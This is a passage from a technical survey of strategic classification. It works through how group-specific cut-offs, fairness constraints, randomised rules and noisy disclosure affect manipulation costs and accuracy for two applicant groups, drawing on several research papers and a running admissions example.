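Instead of subsidising group B, the university could publish both group-optimal thresholds, 0.733 for A and 0.65 for B, and make no errors. Separate thresholds also work in the basic model even if the true thresholds differ, provided σ_A and σ_B are both on the scale.

### What two cut-offs ask of each group

A barely qualified candidate incurs a cost of exactly 1 to reach her own group's cut-off, and one who starts higher incurs less. If both groups share a single true threshold, a qualified member of B never incurs a higher cost than a member of A with the same original score, because the same margin above the true threshold reduces her cost by at least as much. In the running example, an applicant who starts at 0.5 incurs a cost of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B. The social burden is 0.278 in A and 0.208 in B, so it is now higher in the group with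 the lower manipulation costs.

Who gains and who loses depends on the university's previous cut-off. If it was 0.733, nothing changes for A, while 250 qualified members of B gain places and the burden on others in B falls. If it was 0.65, nothing changes for B, but 250 unqualified applicants in A lose their places and the burden on qualified applicants in A rises from 0.156 to 0.278.

The university also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. If members of A could pass as members of B, they would get in with original scores as low as 0.317, and the 250 false positives would return.

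### Separate cut-offs in US law

Hu and colleagues mention a legal obstacle to separate rules, which is explicit in US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, with no exception for cut-offs that would improve accuracy.

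In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. However, a statistically sound scoring system may use age if it doesn't count old age against an applicant, and lenders may run certain special programmes for disadvantaged people or special social needs, within limits that regulators set. An ordinary lender that published one cut-off for white applicants and another for Black applicants would break the law. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

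Neither statute lists income as a protected characteristic, although the lending law protects people whose income comes from public assistance. These two laws leave more room for separate cut-offs if the groups in the model are richer and poorer families than if they are races. The practical difficulty is then verifying a family's income, which people can also misreport.

### Equal selection rates and unequal costs

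Most work on fair classification constrains a statistic of the learner's decisions. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, ask whether the usual constraints also close the gap in burden. They look at selection rates (the share of each group that the learner accepts) and true-positive rates (the share of each group's qualified members that it accepts). They define both rates on the original features, before anyone manipulates them.

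The running example shows that the gap in burden can remain when costs differ. At a common cut-off of 0.70, 30% of each group and half of each group's qualified members meet the cut-off without manipulating, but the burden is 0.225 in A and 0.300 in B.

The gap can remain even when costs are the same. Let r_m be the share of group m below its threshold and d_m their average distance from it. If each unit of score costs α in A and β in B, the difference in average cost over everyone in each group, qualified or not, is

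gap = β × r_B × d_B − α × r_A × d_A

Requiring equal selection rates in groups A and B does not limit how far the people below the threshold in B are from reaching it. Suppose that raising a score by one unit costs 3 in both groups, and that scores are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B. Thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B each select half of the group. People below the threshold are on average 0.1 short of it in A and 0.2 short in B. Even though B has the lower threshold, the cost of reaching it, averaged over the whole group, is 0.30 in B and 0.15 in A.

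Theorems 3.3 and 3.4 in the paper extend this to curved costs. If α is the lowest marginal cost in A and β the highest in B, the formula gives an upper limit on the gap. Theorem 4.1 gives an exact version for several features with linear costs. Keswani and Celis propose that the learner minimise prediction error while keeping the upper limit below a chosen value, such as zero. The learner then needs only rough limits on marginal costs instead of the full cost functions. Proposition 3.2 shows that when the groups have the same costs but B's scores are lower, there is always a pair of group-specific thresholds that brings the gap below zero.

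The proposal fits the classifier to original features, so it does not stop unqualified people from manipulating. Keswani and Celis mostly have in mind cases where manipulation lets people overturn a wrong decision. One of their examples is Black activists who reword inoffensive posts because automated moderation tools would otherwise suppress them. If most manipulation is of this kind, lowering B's manipulation costs does little harm. In admissions, where unqualified applicants also manipulate, lowering those costs would also add false positives.

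They tested the idea on credit scores of about 116,000 white and 16,000 Black Americans, trying every pair of whole-number thresholds from 1 to 100. They assumed that each point cost everyone 1. Among pairs with almost equal selection rates, the gap in burden ranged from 12 points in favour of Black borrowers to 30 points against them. Equal selection therefore says very little about burden in these data. The most accurate pair that met the new constraint was right 86% of the time, compared with 88% without it. (The constraint printed for this experiment has the wrong sign on one term.)

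The other test used census data on about 251,000 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000. Keswani and Celis assumed that every change cost Black people twice as much as white people. An ordinary classifier selected Black people at a rate 11 percentage points lower than white people and produced a burden gap of 2.23. Requiring equal selection rates halved the burden gap to 1.12. Their own constraint cut it to 0.04 and reduced accuracy only from 84% to 82%, but the resulting classifier selected Black people at a rate 24 points higher than white people. The size of that difference depends on the assumed cost ratio.

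### Fair thresholds after candidates respond

A constraint on selection rates may also fail to limit the gap it targets. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) compares an ordinary classifier, which maximises accuracy, with a fair one, which is also designed to limit the gap between groups in selection rates, true-positive rates or false-positive rates. Neither classifier takes a candidate's group as an input, and the learner designs both as if nobody would manipulate. Candidates then respond, and the cost of manipulation is the same in both groups.

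For a single score, Theorem 1 states that the fair classifier becomes less fair than the ordinary one over some range of manipulation budgets if and only if the fair classifier has the higher threshold. A manipulation budget is the most that candidates will spend. The theorem assumes that, as scores rise, group A's share of people with a given score crosses a reference level, such as its share of the population, only once. The gap between the groups is then small at very low and very high thresholds, with a single peak in between.

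Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, that a score x has density 2x in A and 2(1 − x) in B, and that people with original scores of at least 0.6 are qualified. At a threshold of t, the gap in selection rates on original scores is 2t(1 − t), which peaks at t = 0.5. A learner that must keep this gap to at most 32 percentage points chooses 0.8, the most accurate threshold that meets the limit. Raising a score costs 4 per unit in both groups, so everyone can raise their score by up to 0.25.

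| Published threshold | Gap on original scores | Effective threshold | Gap after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (ordinary) | 48.0 points | 0.35 | 45.5 points |
| 0.80 (fair) | 32.0 points | 0.55 | 49.5 points |

Manipulation lowers both effective thresholds by the same amount. The ordinary threshold moves past the point where the gap between the groups is largest, while the fair threshold moves back towards that point, which widens the gap. The fair threshold had narrowed the gap by excluding people just above 0.6, most of whom belong to A, and these people need the least manipulation to be accepted again.

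Theorem 2 describes when a fair classifier will be stricter in this way. It is enough that the gap peaks below the most accurate threshold, as it does here, and that the learner gives fairness a weight within a certain range. (The main text places the most accurate threshold where the chance of being qualified equals the population average. The proof in the appendix gives the correct value, one half.)

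The stricter classifier is more accurate after manipulation, which the word "reversal" obscures. In the example, the fair threshold then misclassifies 5% of people, compared with 25% for the ordinary one. Estornell and colleagues prove a similar result for data that a threshold can separate perfectly. The fairness constraint makes the classifier stricter, which is part of what a learner that anticipated manipulation would do deliberately. Such a learner would publish a threshold of 0.85 and make no errors, with a gap of 48 points. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution when a learner imposes fairness on data from before people could respond, but it doesn't apply when the learner imposes fairness on the outcomes after they respond.

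Unequal costs widen the gap under both classifiers. If raising a score cost only 3 per unit in A, the gap after manipulation would be 50.6 points with the ordinary threshold and 58.0 with the fair one.

Estornell and colleagues looked for the pattern in data on reoffending, law students and crime in local communities, again with simulated manipulation. When classifiers used a single feature, the fair threshold was higher than the ordinary one in nearly every case they show. When classifiers used many features, the reversal was common in the law school and community data across three types of classifier and two methods of imposing fairness. It was infrequent in the reoffending data, where the most predictive features were less closely related to race.

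### Candidates who act before they know their scores

In all the models so far, candidates know their original score and how far they need to raise it. *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) studies manipulation in which they know neither, as when an applicant pays someone else to sit an exam. Unqualified people can incur a fixed cost to have their score drawn from the distribution of qualified people's scores. Qualified people have nothing to gain from this because their scores already come from that distribution. The cost varies between people, and each group has its own distribution of costs.

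At a threshold of θ, manipulation raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance by

gain(θ) = F_0(θ) − F_1(θ)

where F_0 and F_1 are the shares of unqualified and qualified people who score below θ. She manipulates if her cost is no more than this gain. The gain is small at a very low threshold, where almost everyone gets in anyway, and at a very high one, where hardly anyone does. It peaks in between. A constraint therefore encourages manipulation in a group if it moves that group's threshold closer to the peak, and discourages it if it moves the threshold far enough away.

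The learner may use a different threshold for each group. Suppose that in both groups, scores have density 2x among qualified people and 2(1 − x) among unqualified people. The gain at threshold θ is then 2θ(1 − θ), which is largest at θ = 0.5. Costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The learner gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one. Group A makes up 90% of applicants, and 80% of its members are qualified, compared with 20% of group B.

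| Learner | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Unqualified people who manipulate, A | Unqualified people who manipulate, B | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores manipulation | 0.20 | 0.80 | 32% | 32% | 60 points |
| Anticipates it | 0.13 | 0.95 | 23% | 10% | 88 points |
| Anticipates it and equalises true-positive rates | 0.16 | 0.16 | 27% | 27% | 0 |

A learner that anticipates manipulation moves both thresholds away from the peak, lowering A's and raising B's. (In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, anticipation always raised the threshold instead.) These shifts widen the gap between the groups, as Theorem 5.4 predicts when most of one group is worth accepting and most of the other is not. The fairness constraint then brings the thresholds together and encourages manipulation in both groups.

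If instead 99% of A were qualified and A made up 96% of applicants, the constraint would raise manipulation in A from 2% to 7% and lower it in B from 10% to 7%. Zhang and colleagues also give conditions under which a constraint discourages manipulation in both groups. A regulator cannot predict which of these outcomes to expect without knowing the score distributions, the manipulation costs, the share of qualified people in each group and the group sizes.

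In their tests on credit scores, with assumed manipulation costs, the gap in true-positive rates between white and Black borrowers was 0.136 when the learner ignored manipulation. The gap was 0.355 when the learner anticipated manipulation and the groups had the same costs, and 0.556 when Black borrowers had lower costs than white borrowers. Lower costs hurt a group here because the learner responds with a stricter threshold for that group alone. In the model of Hu and colleagues, group A avoids this because the groups share a threshold, so the learner can't raise it for A without raising it for B.

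A fairness constraint can also raise the payoff of a learner that doesn't anticipate manipulation. In one simulation with white and Asian borrowers, equalising true-positive rates raised the lender's average payoff from −0.190 to −0.189 in the white group and from 0.024 to 0.034 in the Asian group. These gains are small and again depend on assumed manipulation costs.

### Minimising the worst group's error rate

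Diana and colleagues constrain errors measured after candidates respond, which avoids fitting a fair rule to data that manipulation will change. Their learner minimises the highest group error rate, which gave a cut-off of 0.692 in the running example. In a second version, the learner minimises the overall error rate among the rules that come close to this minimum.

Their algorithm for separable costs extends the one by Hardt and colleagues. Each group g now has its own cost function, which attaches a value b_g(z) to the new features z. Lemma 3.2 shows that for any rule, however complicated, another rule accepts exactly the same people by requiring

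b_g(z) ≥ t_g for every group g

This rule has one threshold for each group's cost function, and every candidate must meet all of them. The learner can therefore classify a candidate without information about their group, but it needs the group of each person in its sample.

For each person in the sample, the algorithm works out the highest value of each b_g that she can reach before her cost gets to 1. It only needs to try these values and one that nobody can reach as thresholds. The algorithm tries every combination, calculates each group's error rate, and keeps the combination for which the highest group error rate is lowest. A sample of 1,000 people gives about a million combinations with two groups and a trillion with four. Theorem 3.3 guarantees a result close to the best possible if the smallest group in the sample is large enough.

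In Diana and colleagues' main example, the groups' costs differ only by a constant factor. All the thresholds are then on the same scale and only the strictest has any effect, so about 1,000 cut-offs are enough. The running example is of this kind, so the method can't do better there than a single cut-off.

Several thresholds help if each group finds something easy that the other finds hard. Suppose that raising a test score is costly for A and free for B, while improving an essay is costly for B and free for A. A rule that requires both a high test score and a good essay restrains A through the test and B through the essay. The university gets the effect of separate cut-offs from a single public rule. The cost condition excludes this case because it requires that no change cost B less than it costs A.

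For costs that are not separable, the learner repeatedly trains a classifier on weighted data, giving more weight to groups with high error rates. It then picks one of these classifiers at random and publishes it before anyone responds. With two groups, it takes about 2,200 rounds to bring the higher group error rate within 5 percentage points of its lowest possible value. The theory assumes that each round finds the best classifier for the current weights. This is usually too hard in practice, so the experiments use a shortcut.

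In those experiments, when all groups could manipulate equally far, the method did only slightly better than offsetting average manipulation on three of four datasets. When smaller groups could manipulate further, offsetting the average gave the worst-served group an error rate up to 1.42 times the method's on German credit records and 1.17 times on reoffending data.

Two groups can have equal error rates and still be treated unequally. At a cut-off of 0.692, all the errors in A are undeserved acceptances and all those in B are undeserved rejections. Diana and colleagues suggest extending the method to particular kinds of error, such as false positives.

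### Candidates who do not know which constraint applies

If the learner does set different thresholds for fairness reasons, it also has to decide what to tell candidates. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, propose a middle course between publishing the fairness constraint and hiding it. Candidates learn which constraints the learner might be using, such as equal selection rates or none at all, but not which one it has chosen. They start with a probability for each and update it after every acceptance or rejection:

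new belief in m ∝ old belief in m × (probability of this decision under m)^η

Agents learn faster when η is higher. In each round, they change their features in the way that gives them the best expected payoff under their current beliefs.

Theorem 1 compares the two extremes and states that hiding the constraint reduces the number of qualified people who get in. This would happen in the running example if the university used separate cut-offs but applicants believed that a common cut-off of 0.70 applied. The university would reject 1,000 qualified members of A who started below 0.733 and stopped short of their real cut-off. It would also reject 150 qualified members of B who gave up because they thought they needed 0.70. The published proof is less convincing. It counts members of B as wrongly rejected when they aim above their real threshold, but everyone in its model reaches the threshold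 they aim for, so these members would meet their real threshold too.

Hiding which fairness constraint a learner uses wouldn't prevent the reversal that Estornell and colleagues found, which is the basis of the case against full disclosure. The reversal occurs because the learner fails to anticipate how candidates will respond to its published threshold, and they can respond without knowing why the learner chose it.

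The effect of partial disclosure also fades over time. Theorem 2 shows that candidates' beliefs converge on the true constraint, as long as their experiences let them distinguish it from the others. Under Theorem 3, the gap between groups is smaller than with full disclosure, but once candidates know the constraint, the two policies should lead to the same behaviour. The paper's figures suggest this too. With the slowest learning rate in one set of simulations, the gap in selection rates rose from 0.170 after 5 rounds to 0.188 after 40, while the measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.545 to 0.573. With the fastest, both started higher and ended higher, at 0.196 and 0.597. Lv and colleagues still report smaller gaps than under full disclosure on all four of their datasets over 40 rounds, and a university applicant would apply only once or twice.

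### Conflicting aims in the running example

The table shows what the university would have to publish to meet each aim with the fewest errors, given 3,000 applicants in each group. All rates are measured after manipulation, and the burden gap is B's burden minus A's.

| Aim | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Burden gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true-positive rates, one cut-off | 0.65 | 0.65 | 250 in A | 0 | 0.052 |
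| Equal false-positive rates, one cut-off | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0 | 250 in B | 0.093 |
| Lowest worst-group error, one cut-off | 0.692 | 0.692 | 125 in A | 125 in B | 0.071 |
| Equal burden, one cut-off | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1,000 in A, 750 in B | 0 | 0 |
| Equal selection rates, one cut-off | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1,200 in each | 0 | 0 |
| No errors, two cut-offs | 0.733 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | −0.069 |
| Equal burden, two cut-offs | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0 | 116 in B | 0 |

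If the university uses one cut-off for every group, requiring equal true-positive rates moves that cut-off to one end of the undominated range, and requiring equal false-positive rates moves it to the other. Requiring equal burden moves it far below the range, to a point where no qualified applicant has to manipulate. To equalize selection rates, the university must accept everybody or nobody.

Using a separate cut-off for each group removes most of these conflicts. The accurate pair selects 60% of each group and also equalises both error rates, but only because the groups are equally qualified. If the true threshold for B were 0.3, the accurate cut-offs would be 0.733 for A and 0.55 for B, and they would select 60% of A and 70% of B. Equalising selection rates would then cause at least 300 errors.

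Equalising burdens still reduces accuracy even when the groups are equally qualified, because the accurate pair of cut-offs leaves A with the higher burden. Raising B's cut-off to 0.689 equalises burdens with the fewest errors, but it increases the burden on qualified members of B, shuts out 116 of them, and benefits nobody in A. Keswani and Celis's constraint avoids this result when its limit is zero, because it requires only that B's burden be no higher than A's, which is already true of the accurate pair.

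## Noise, randomised decisions and partial disclosure

So far, almost every rule has given each score a definite yes or no, and most candidates have known the rule exactly. With a cut-off, the last small rise in a score turns certain rejection into certain acceptance, so raising a score a long way to reach the cut-off can be worth the cost. If the chance of acceptance instead rises gradually with the score, a small rise in the score improves that chance only slightly, which may not be worth the cost.

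Braverman and Garg give an example with two possible scores. Half of the candidates score 1 and are unqualified, and the other half score 2 and are qualified. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. Any rule without randomness gets half of its decisions wrong, because if it accepts only 2s, everyone will present a 2. Suppose the learner instead accepts every candidate with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1. Moving up then improves a candidate's chance of acceptance by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so she gains nothing by it, and Braverman and Garg assume that a candidate who would only break even stays where she is. The learner is right about all the qualified candidates and half of the others, so it is 75% accurate.

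### A lottery around the true threshold

In the running example, the true threshold is 0.4, and raising a score costs 3 per unit in A and 4 in B. Suppose the university rejects everyone below 0.233, accepts everyone above 0.567, and raises the chance of acceptance steadily from 0 to 1 in between. The chance then rises by 3 per unit of score, which is no more than the cost in either group, so nobody manipulates. The table compares this lottery with two cut-offs, for 3,000 applicants in each group.

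| Rule | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Average payoff of qualified members of A | Average payoff of qualified members of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.65 | 250 in A | 0 | 0.844 | 0.792 |
| Cut-off of 0.733 | 0 | 250 in B | 0.722 | 0.653 |
| Lottery | 125 in each | 125 in each | 0.931 | 0.931 |

The lottery gives applicants with the same original score the same chance, whichever group they belong to. Qualified applicants do better on average because they spend nothing on manipulation. But the university makes 500 errors instead of 250, so it wouldn't choose the lottery if it cared only about accuracy.

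Braverman and Garg therefore judge rules by their efficiency, defined as accuracy minus the manipulation costs of qualified candidates, averaged over the whole population. In the running example, the most efficient cut-off, 0.65, has an efficiency of 0.849, while the lottery has an efficiency of 0.917. They prove (Theorem 1) that when everyone has the same cost function, some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to manipulate.

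The proof starts from any rule f and works out the best payoff that a candidate with features x could get under it after paying for manipulation:

g(x) = max over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)]

The learner then accepts a candidate at x with probability g(x). Nobody gains by manipulating under the new rule. A qualified candidate's chance of acceptance falls by no more than the amount she used to spend on manipulation, and an unqualified candidate's chance does not rise, so efficiency is at least as high as before. This argument requires the learner to weigh a unit of spending at least as heavily as a unit of accuracy. It also requires a single cost function, since two groups with different costs would have different values of g at the same x.

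If the university could run a separate lottery for each group, the chance could rise by 4 per unit in B, and the university would make 188 errors there, compared with 250 in A. Braverman and Garg point out that higher manipulation costs are then an advantage, because the learner can separate the qualified from the unqualified more sharply. Group B is at a disadvantage in the basic model because it has to share a rule with A.

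Randomness can also improve accuracy when the scale is too short for a cut-off to offset manipulation. In the earlier example where raising a score costs 1.5 per unit in A, the best cut-off makes 1,200 errors. A lottery makes 1,000 if the chance of acceptance rises by 1.5 per unit, from 0 at a score of 0.067 to 1 at 0.733.

Braverman and Garg also claim that a randomised rule can separate candidates who can take on each other's features for free, but this depends on how candidates break ties. In their example, candidates can switch between scores of 1 and 2 for free, moving from either score to 3 costs 0.9, and only candidates who start at 1 are unqualified. The learner always accepts a 3, never accepts a 2, and accepts a 1 with probability 0.1. Candidates who start at 1 stay there and those who start at 2 move to 3, which makes the learner about 97% accurate. But a candidate who starts at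 2 could just as well move to 1, since either move gives her a payoff of 0.1.

### The temptation to abandon the lottery

Once a lottery has led everyone to present their original score, the university can see exactly who is qualified. It could then ignore the lottery, admit everyone who scored 0.4 or higher and make no errors. But if applicants expected this, they would manipulate their scores to reach 0.4, and the university would make 1,750 errors.

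Theorem 2 shows that this temptation arises whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every deterministic one, because the learner can then do better by departing from the rule after candidates have responded. If the learner could not gain this way, then wherever it accepted people with a probability between 0 and 1, exactly half of the people presenting those features would have to be qualified. Otherwise it would prefer to accept or reject them all. Randomising would then add nothing to accuracy. Deterministic rules can need commitment too. Once applicants have responded to a cut-off of 0.70, the university would prefer to accept those who present scores between 0.40 and 0.45, all of whom are qualified members of B.

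The law may also require the same outcome for applicants with identical features. A lottery that works for one university may fail if several use it, because a higher test score helps an applicant at every university that draws separately. If she applies to three, her chance of getting at least one place rises three times as fast near the bottom of the range as it would at a single university, so manipulation becomes worthwhile again.

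### Noise that the learner cannot remove

Braverman and Garg's solution is to make the features themselves noisier. Applicants can raise their underlying level, for example by cramming, but can't control the random part of the result. Suppose the admissions test adds a random amount between −1/6 and 1/6 to every score, with all amounts equally likely. With a cut-off of 0.4, an applicant's chance of getting in is then exactly the same as in the lottery above. The university has no reason to depart from this cut-off, because it sees only the noisy scores, and applicants who score above 0.4 are more likely than not to be qualified, while those below are not.

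They test the idea in an example where the two groups are equally qualified but have different costs. True scores are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation t, and someone with score y is qualified with probability ½ + y/(2d), where d is much larger than t. If members of a group can climb by up to k, the learner's accuracy in that group at a published threshold σ is approximately

½ + t/(√(2π) × d) × exp(−(σ − k)²/(2t²))

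Accuracy is highest when the cut-off σ equals k and falls as σ moves away from k in either direction. If the two groups' values of k differ by no more than t, the most accurate common cut-off lies closer to the larger group's k. The minority is therefore classified less accurately than the majority, whether its manipulation costs are higher or lower than the majority's (Theorem 3).

The decision-maker now adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to the score and sets the cut-off at 0. The noise's density is never higher than 1/(√(2π) × s), so raising the underlying score by D improves the chance of acceptance by at most D/(√(2π) × s). Raising it by D costs D/k. Nobody manipulates if s is at least k/√(2π) for the group with the larger k, and both groups then have the same accuracy (Theorem 4).

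To show that noise can also raise overall accuracy (Theorem 5), Braverman and Garg set the groups' longest climbs at 0.11t and 1.11t and the noise at 0.44t. A learner that accepts nobody is right half the time, so the table gives each learner's improvement over 50% as a share of the possible improvement.

| Size of the smaller group | Larger group, no noise | Smaller group, no noise | Everyone, no noise | Everyone, with noise |
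|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 91% |
| 20% | 99% | 70% | 93% | 91% |

Their proof uses equally large groups, where noise improves accuracy. If the minority is 20% of the population, noise still removes the disparity but makes the learner slightly less accurate overall. Noise improves accuracy only if the minority is more than about 26% of the population. The changes in accuracy are also tiny, because the example requires scores to be weak evidence of qualification. If d is 10t, accuracy with equal groups rises only from 53.5% to 53.6%.

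### Competition for a limited number of places

Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, study a school that can admit only a fixed share of applicants. Admission therefore depends on an applicant's rank rather than her score, and her best level of effort depends on everyone else's. They prove that competition leaves the ranking unchanged. Everyone in contention works just hard enough to stop those below from overtaking, and the same people get in as would have if nobody had made an effort. Unlike the learners in most of the models above, this school values the effort, because it wants high scores.

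The groups have the same distribution of skill, but effort raises scores more in A than in B. A member of B therefore needs more effort to reach a given score than an equally skilled member of A. The school can admit only the highest-ranked applicants, or it can hold a lottery among a larger share of applicants.

Suppose 3,000 people from each group compete for 1,200 places, and the same effort yields a 20% lower score in group B. The table uses the skill and effort functions from the paper's illustrations. The last two columns give the payoff of an applicant at the 95th percentile of skill in her group.

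| Admission rule | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Payoff in A | Payoff in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 29% | 11% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Lottery among the top 50% | 22% | 18% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Lottery among everyone | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The wider lottery helps B because more of its members qualify for the draw, and those who do need less effort to stay in it. The gap in payoffs between equally skilled applicants from the two groups at the 95th percentile falls from 0.45 to 0.03. Liu and colleagues prove that widening the lottery always narrows the gap for applicants skilled enough to enter the draw whichever group they belong to. Widening it also raises B's share of places for a large class of skill distributions.

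The drawback is that the average score of admitted students halves in the example when the school switches to a lottery among the top 50%. The lottery also rejects many of the most skilled applicants. If the qualified applicants are the most skilled 20% of each group, ordinary admission rejects 267 qualified members of B and none of A, while the lottery rejects 360 from each group.

Randomness can sometimes help the school, however. When there is a long tail of very skilled applicants, a school can do better by giving top scorers a higher chance of admission than others who might get in, instead of guaranteeing a place to everyone above a single cut-off. Applicants then compete for the higher chance, which raises the top scores.

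### Similar candidates and different outcomes

Randomness can also narrow differences between individuals. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) applies the principle that people with similar features should get similar treatment. It requires the difference between two people's chances of acceptance to be at most a constant times the distance between their original features, and sets a similar limit on the difference between the manipulation costs they incur.

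A deterministic threshold violates both requirements, whatever the constants. In the running example, with a cut-off of 0.70, a member of A who starts just below 0.367 spends nothing and is rejected, while one who starts just above it spends almost 1 and is accepted. Any cut-off creates a jump in outcomes, even without manipulation, but manipulation adds a jump in spending.

Zuo and Khalili's remedy is to draw the threshold at random from a range, without concentrating too much probability on any part of it. They find the most accurate distribution by linear programming. In their model, candidates respond to the threshold after the draw, so they still manipulate. The uncertainty could discourage manipulation only if it lasted until candidates had acted.

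Drawing the threshold in this way also leaves the difference between the groups unchanged. Suppose the university draws a threshold between 0.65 and 0.733, with every value equally likely, and then announces it. An applicant with an original score of 0.42 always gets in if she belongs to A, but has only a 24% chance if she belongs to B.

The loss of accuracy varied by dataset in the experiments, which again used assumed manipulation costs. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted people who are qualified with the share of qualified people who are accepted. On credit scores, the largest difference in outcomes per unit of distance fell from 4.4 to 0.1, while F1 fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On law school data, reducing that difference from 3.2 to 0.6 lowered F1 from 0.68 to 0.59. The gap in selection rates between racial groups hardly changed on the credit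 data and rose slightly, from 44 to 48 percentage points, on the law school data.

### Candidates who see a noisy version of the rule

A learner can also keep its decisions deterministic but tell candidates less about them. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies a learner that gives each candidate a noisy signal of the weights in its scoring rule. The model scores candidates on a continuous scale with no accept-or-reject threshold, so each additional point is worth the same and there are no false positives or false negatives.

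Start with a single feature whose true weight is w. A candidate sees w + sZ, where s is the amount of noise and Z is a standard normal draw. Changing the feature by D costs ½ × a × D² in group A and ½ × b × D² in group B, with a below b. A naive candidate takes the signal at face value, so in group A she chooses

D = (w + sZ)/a

Her score rises by wD, which averages w²/a because the noise cancels out. Her cost doesn't average out in the same way, because it depends on the square of D. It averages (w² + s²)/(2a), which leaves an average net gain of (w² − s²)/(2a). With several features whose costs are separate, the gaps between the groups are

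score gap = Σ wᵢ² × (1/aᵢ − 1/bᵢ)

utility gap = ½ × Σ (wᵢ² − s²) × (1/aᵢ − 1/bᵢ)

Scores are always higher in group A, and the size of the gap doesn't depend on the noise. The utility gap shrinks as noise increases, then reverses and grows without limit. The paper's definition of the utility gap omits the ½ in the cost, but its theorem includes it. In the paper's example, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the costs are 2 and 1 for group A and 4 and 3 for group B.

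| Noise | Average net gain in A | Average net gain in B | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 0.67 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.250 |

Noise hurts members of A more because their low costs lead them to respond more strongly to every signal, including misleading ones. Avasarala and colleagues suggest that a learner interested in fairness could choose the noise level at which the gap vanishes. At that level, A has lost 91% of its gain and B 80%, so the groups are equal only because both are much worse off.

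Noise can have a similar effect when the decision uses a threshold. Suppose the university's cut-off is 0.70, but half of the applicants in each group believe it is 0.65 and half believe it is 0.75. Those who aim for 0.65 spend money and still miss the cut-off, while those who aim for 0.75 spend more than they need to. The average payoff over all members falls from 0.467 to 0.275 in A and from 0.425 to 0.275 in B. The gap disappears because A's greater loss among those who aim too low offsets its advantage over B among those who aim too high. If more applicants underestimated the cut-off than overestimated it, B would have the higher average payoff.

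### Candidates who allow for the noise

Bayesian candidates know that the signal is noisy and combine it with what they already believed. Suppose they start with a best guess of w₀ for the weight and a standard deviation of γ around it. They give the signal a weight of

β = γ²/(γ² + s²)

and their best guess the remaining weight of 1 − β. With one feature, the average net gain in A is

[w² − (1 − β)² × (w − w₀)² − β²s²]/(2a)

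The formula for B has b in place of a. The first deduction is the loss from relying on a mistaken initial guess, and it grows with the noise. The second is the loss from responding to noise, and it rises only until s reaches γ, after which candidates increasingly ignore the signal. Both losses are bounded, so the gap between the groups is too.

The second loss also explains why the gap can be smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. Suppose the candidates in the paper's two-feature example guess both weights correctly on average, and γ is 1. The utility gap is 0.208 with full disclosure, falls to 0.094 when the noise is 1, and returns to 0.208 as the signal becomes useless. With a larger γ, the gap can reverse at intermediate noise and then favour A again, so the groups gain equally at two noise levels.

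Avasarala and colleagues say that the gap is often smallest at intermediate transparency. With one feature, the gap falls and then rises as noise increases only if the true weight is within 0.71γ of the candidates' initial guess. This happens about half the time if their beliefs are well calibrated. When the guess is further off, the gap falls steadily and may pass through zero and stay reversed. Averaged over the rules that well-calibrated candidates consider possible, the gap is smallest when the learner discloses nothing. On average, less information hurts both groups, but it hurts A more because A could have used it more.

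### Groups that learn the rule from their peers

The groups may also have different information about the rule. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022), the learner doesn't reveal its rule, and people infer it from the features and scores of others in their group. They can learn a feature's weight only if that feature varies among their peers. If nobody in a group has ever had a mortgage, for instance, its members can't tell how much having one affects the score. Changes to features in this model are real improvements, and the learner chooses its rule to maximise total improvement.

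Such a learner may give extra weight to features that both groups understand. In one of the paper's examples, three features affect true quality with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group knows about the first and third features, the other knows about the second and third, and both face the same costs. A rule with the true weights produces a total improvement of 1.11. Three equal weights produce 1.15, because they encourage both groups to work on the third feature.

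When costs are equal, the gap in improvement is at most the distance between the parts of the true rule that the two groups can see. The actual gap can be far below this limit. In the example, the limit is 0.94, but both groups improve equally. In a test on Taiwanese credit data with groups defined by education, the limit was 0.52 and the gap was 0.05. When Bechavod and colleagues used census data and grouped people by country, the limit was 0.89 and the gap was 0.66.

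Differences in information can't by themselves lower a group's true quality under the learner's best rule. If one group's costs are a constant multiple of the other's, as in the running example, neither group's quality falls. Quality can fall only if the costs differ in a more complicated way. In the paper's example, only the second of two features matters for quality. One group can easily raise the second feature while lowering the first, so the learner gives the first a negative weight. The other group can see only the first feature, and its two features tend to move together. Its members respond by lowering the first feature, which also lowers the second.

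### Announcing several possible rules

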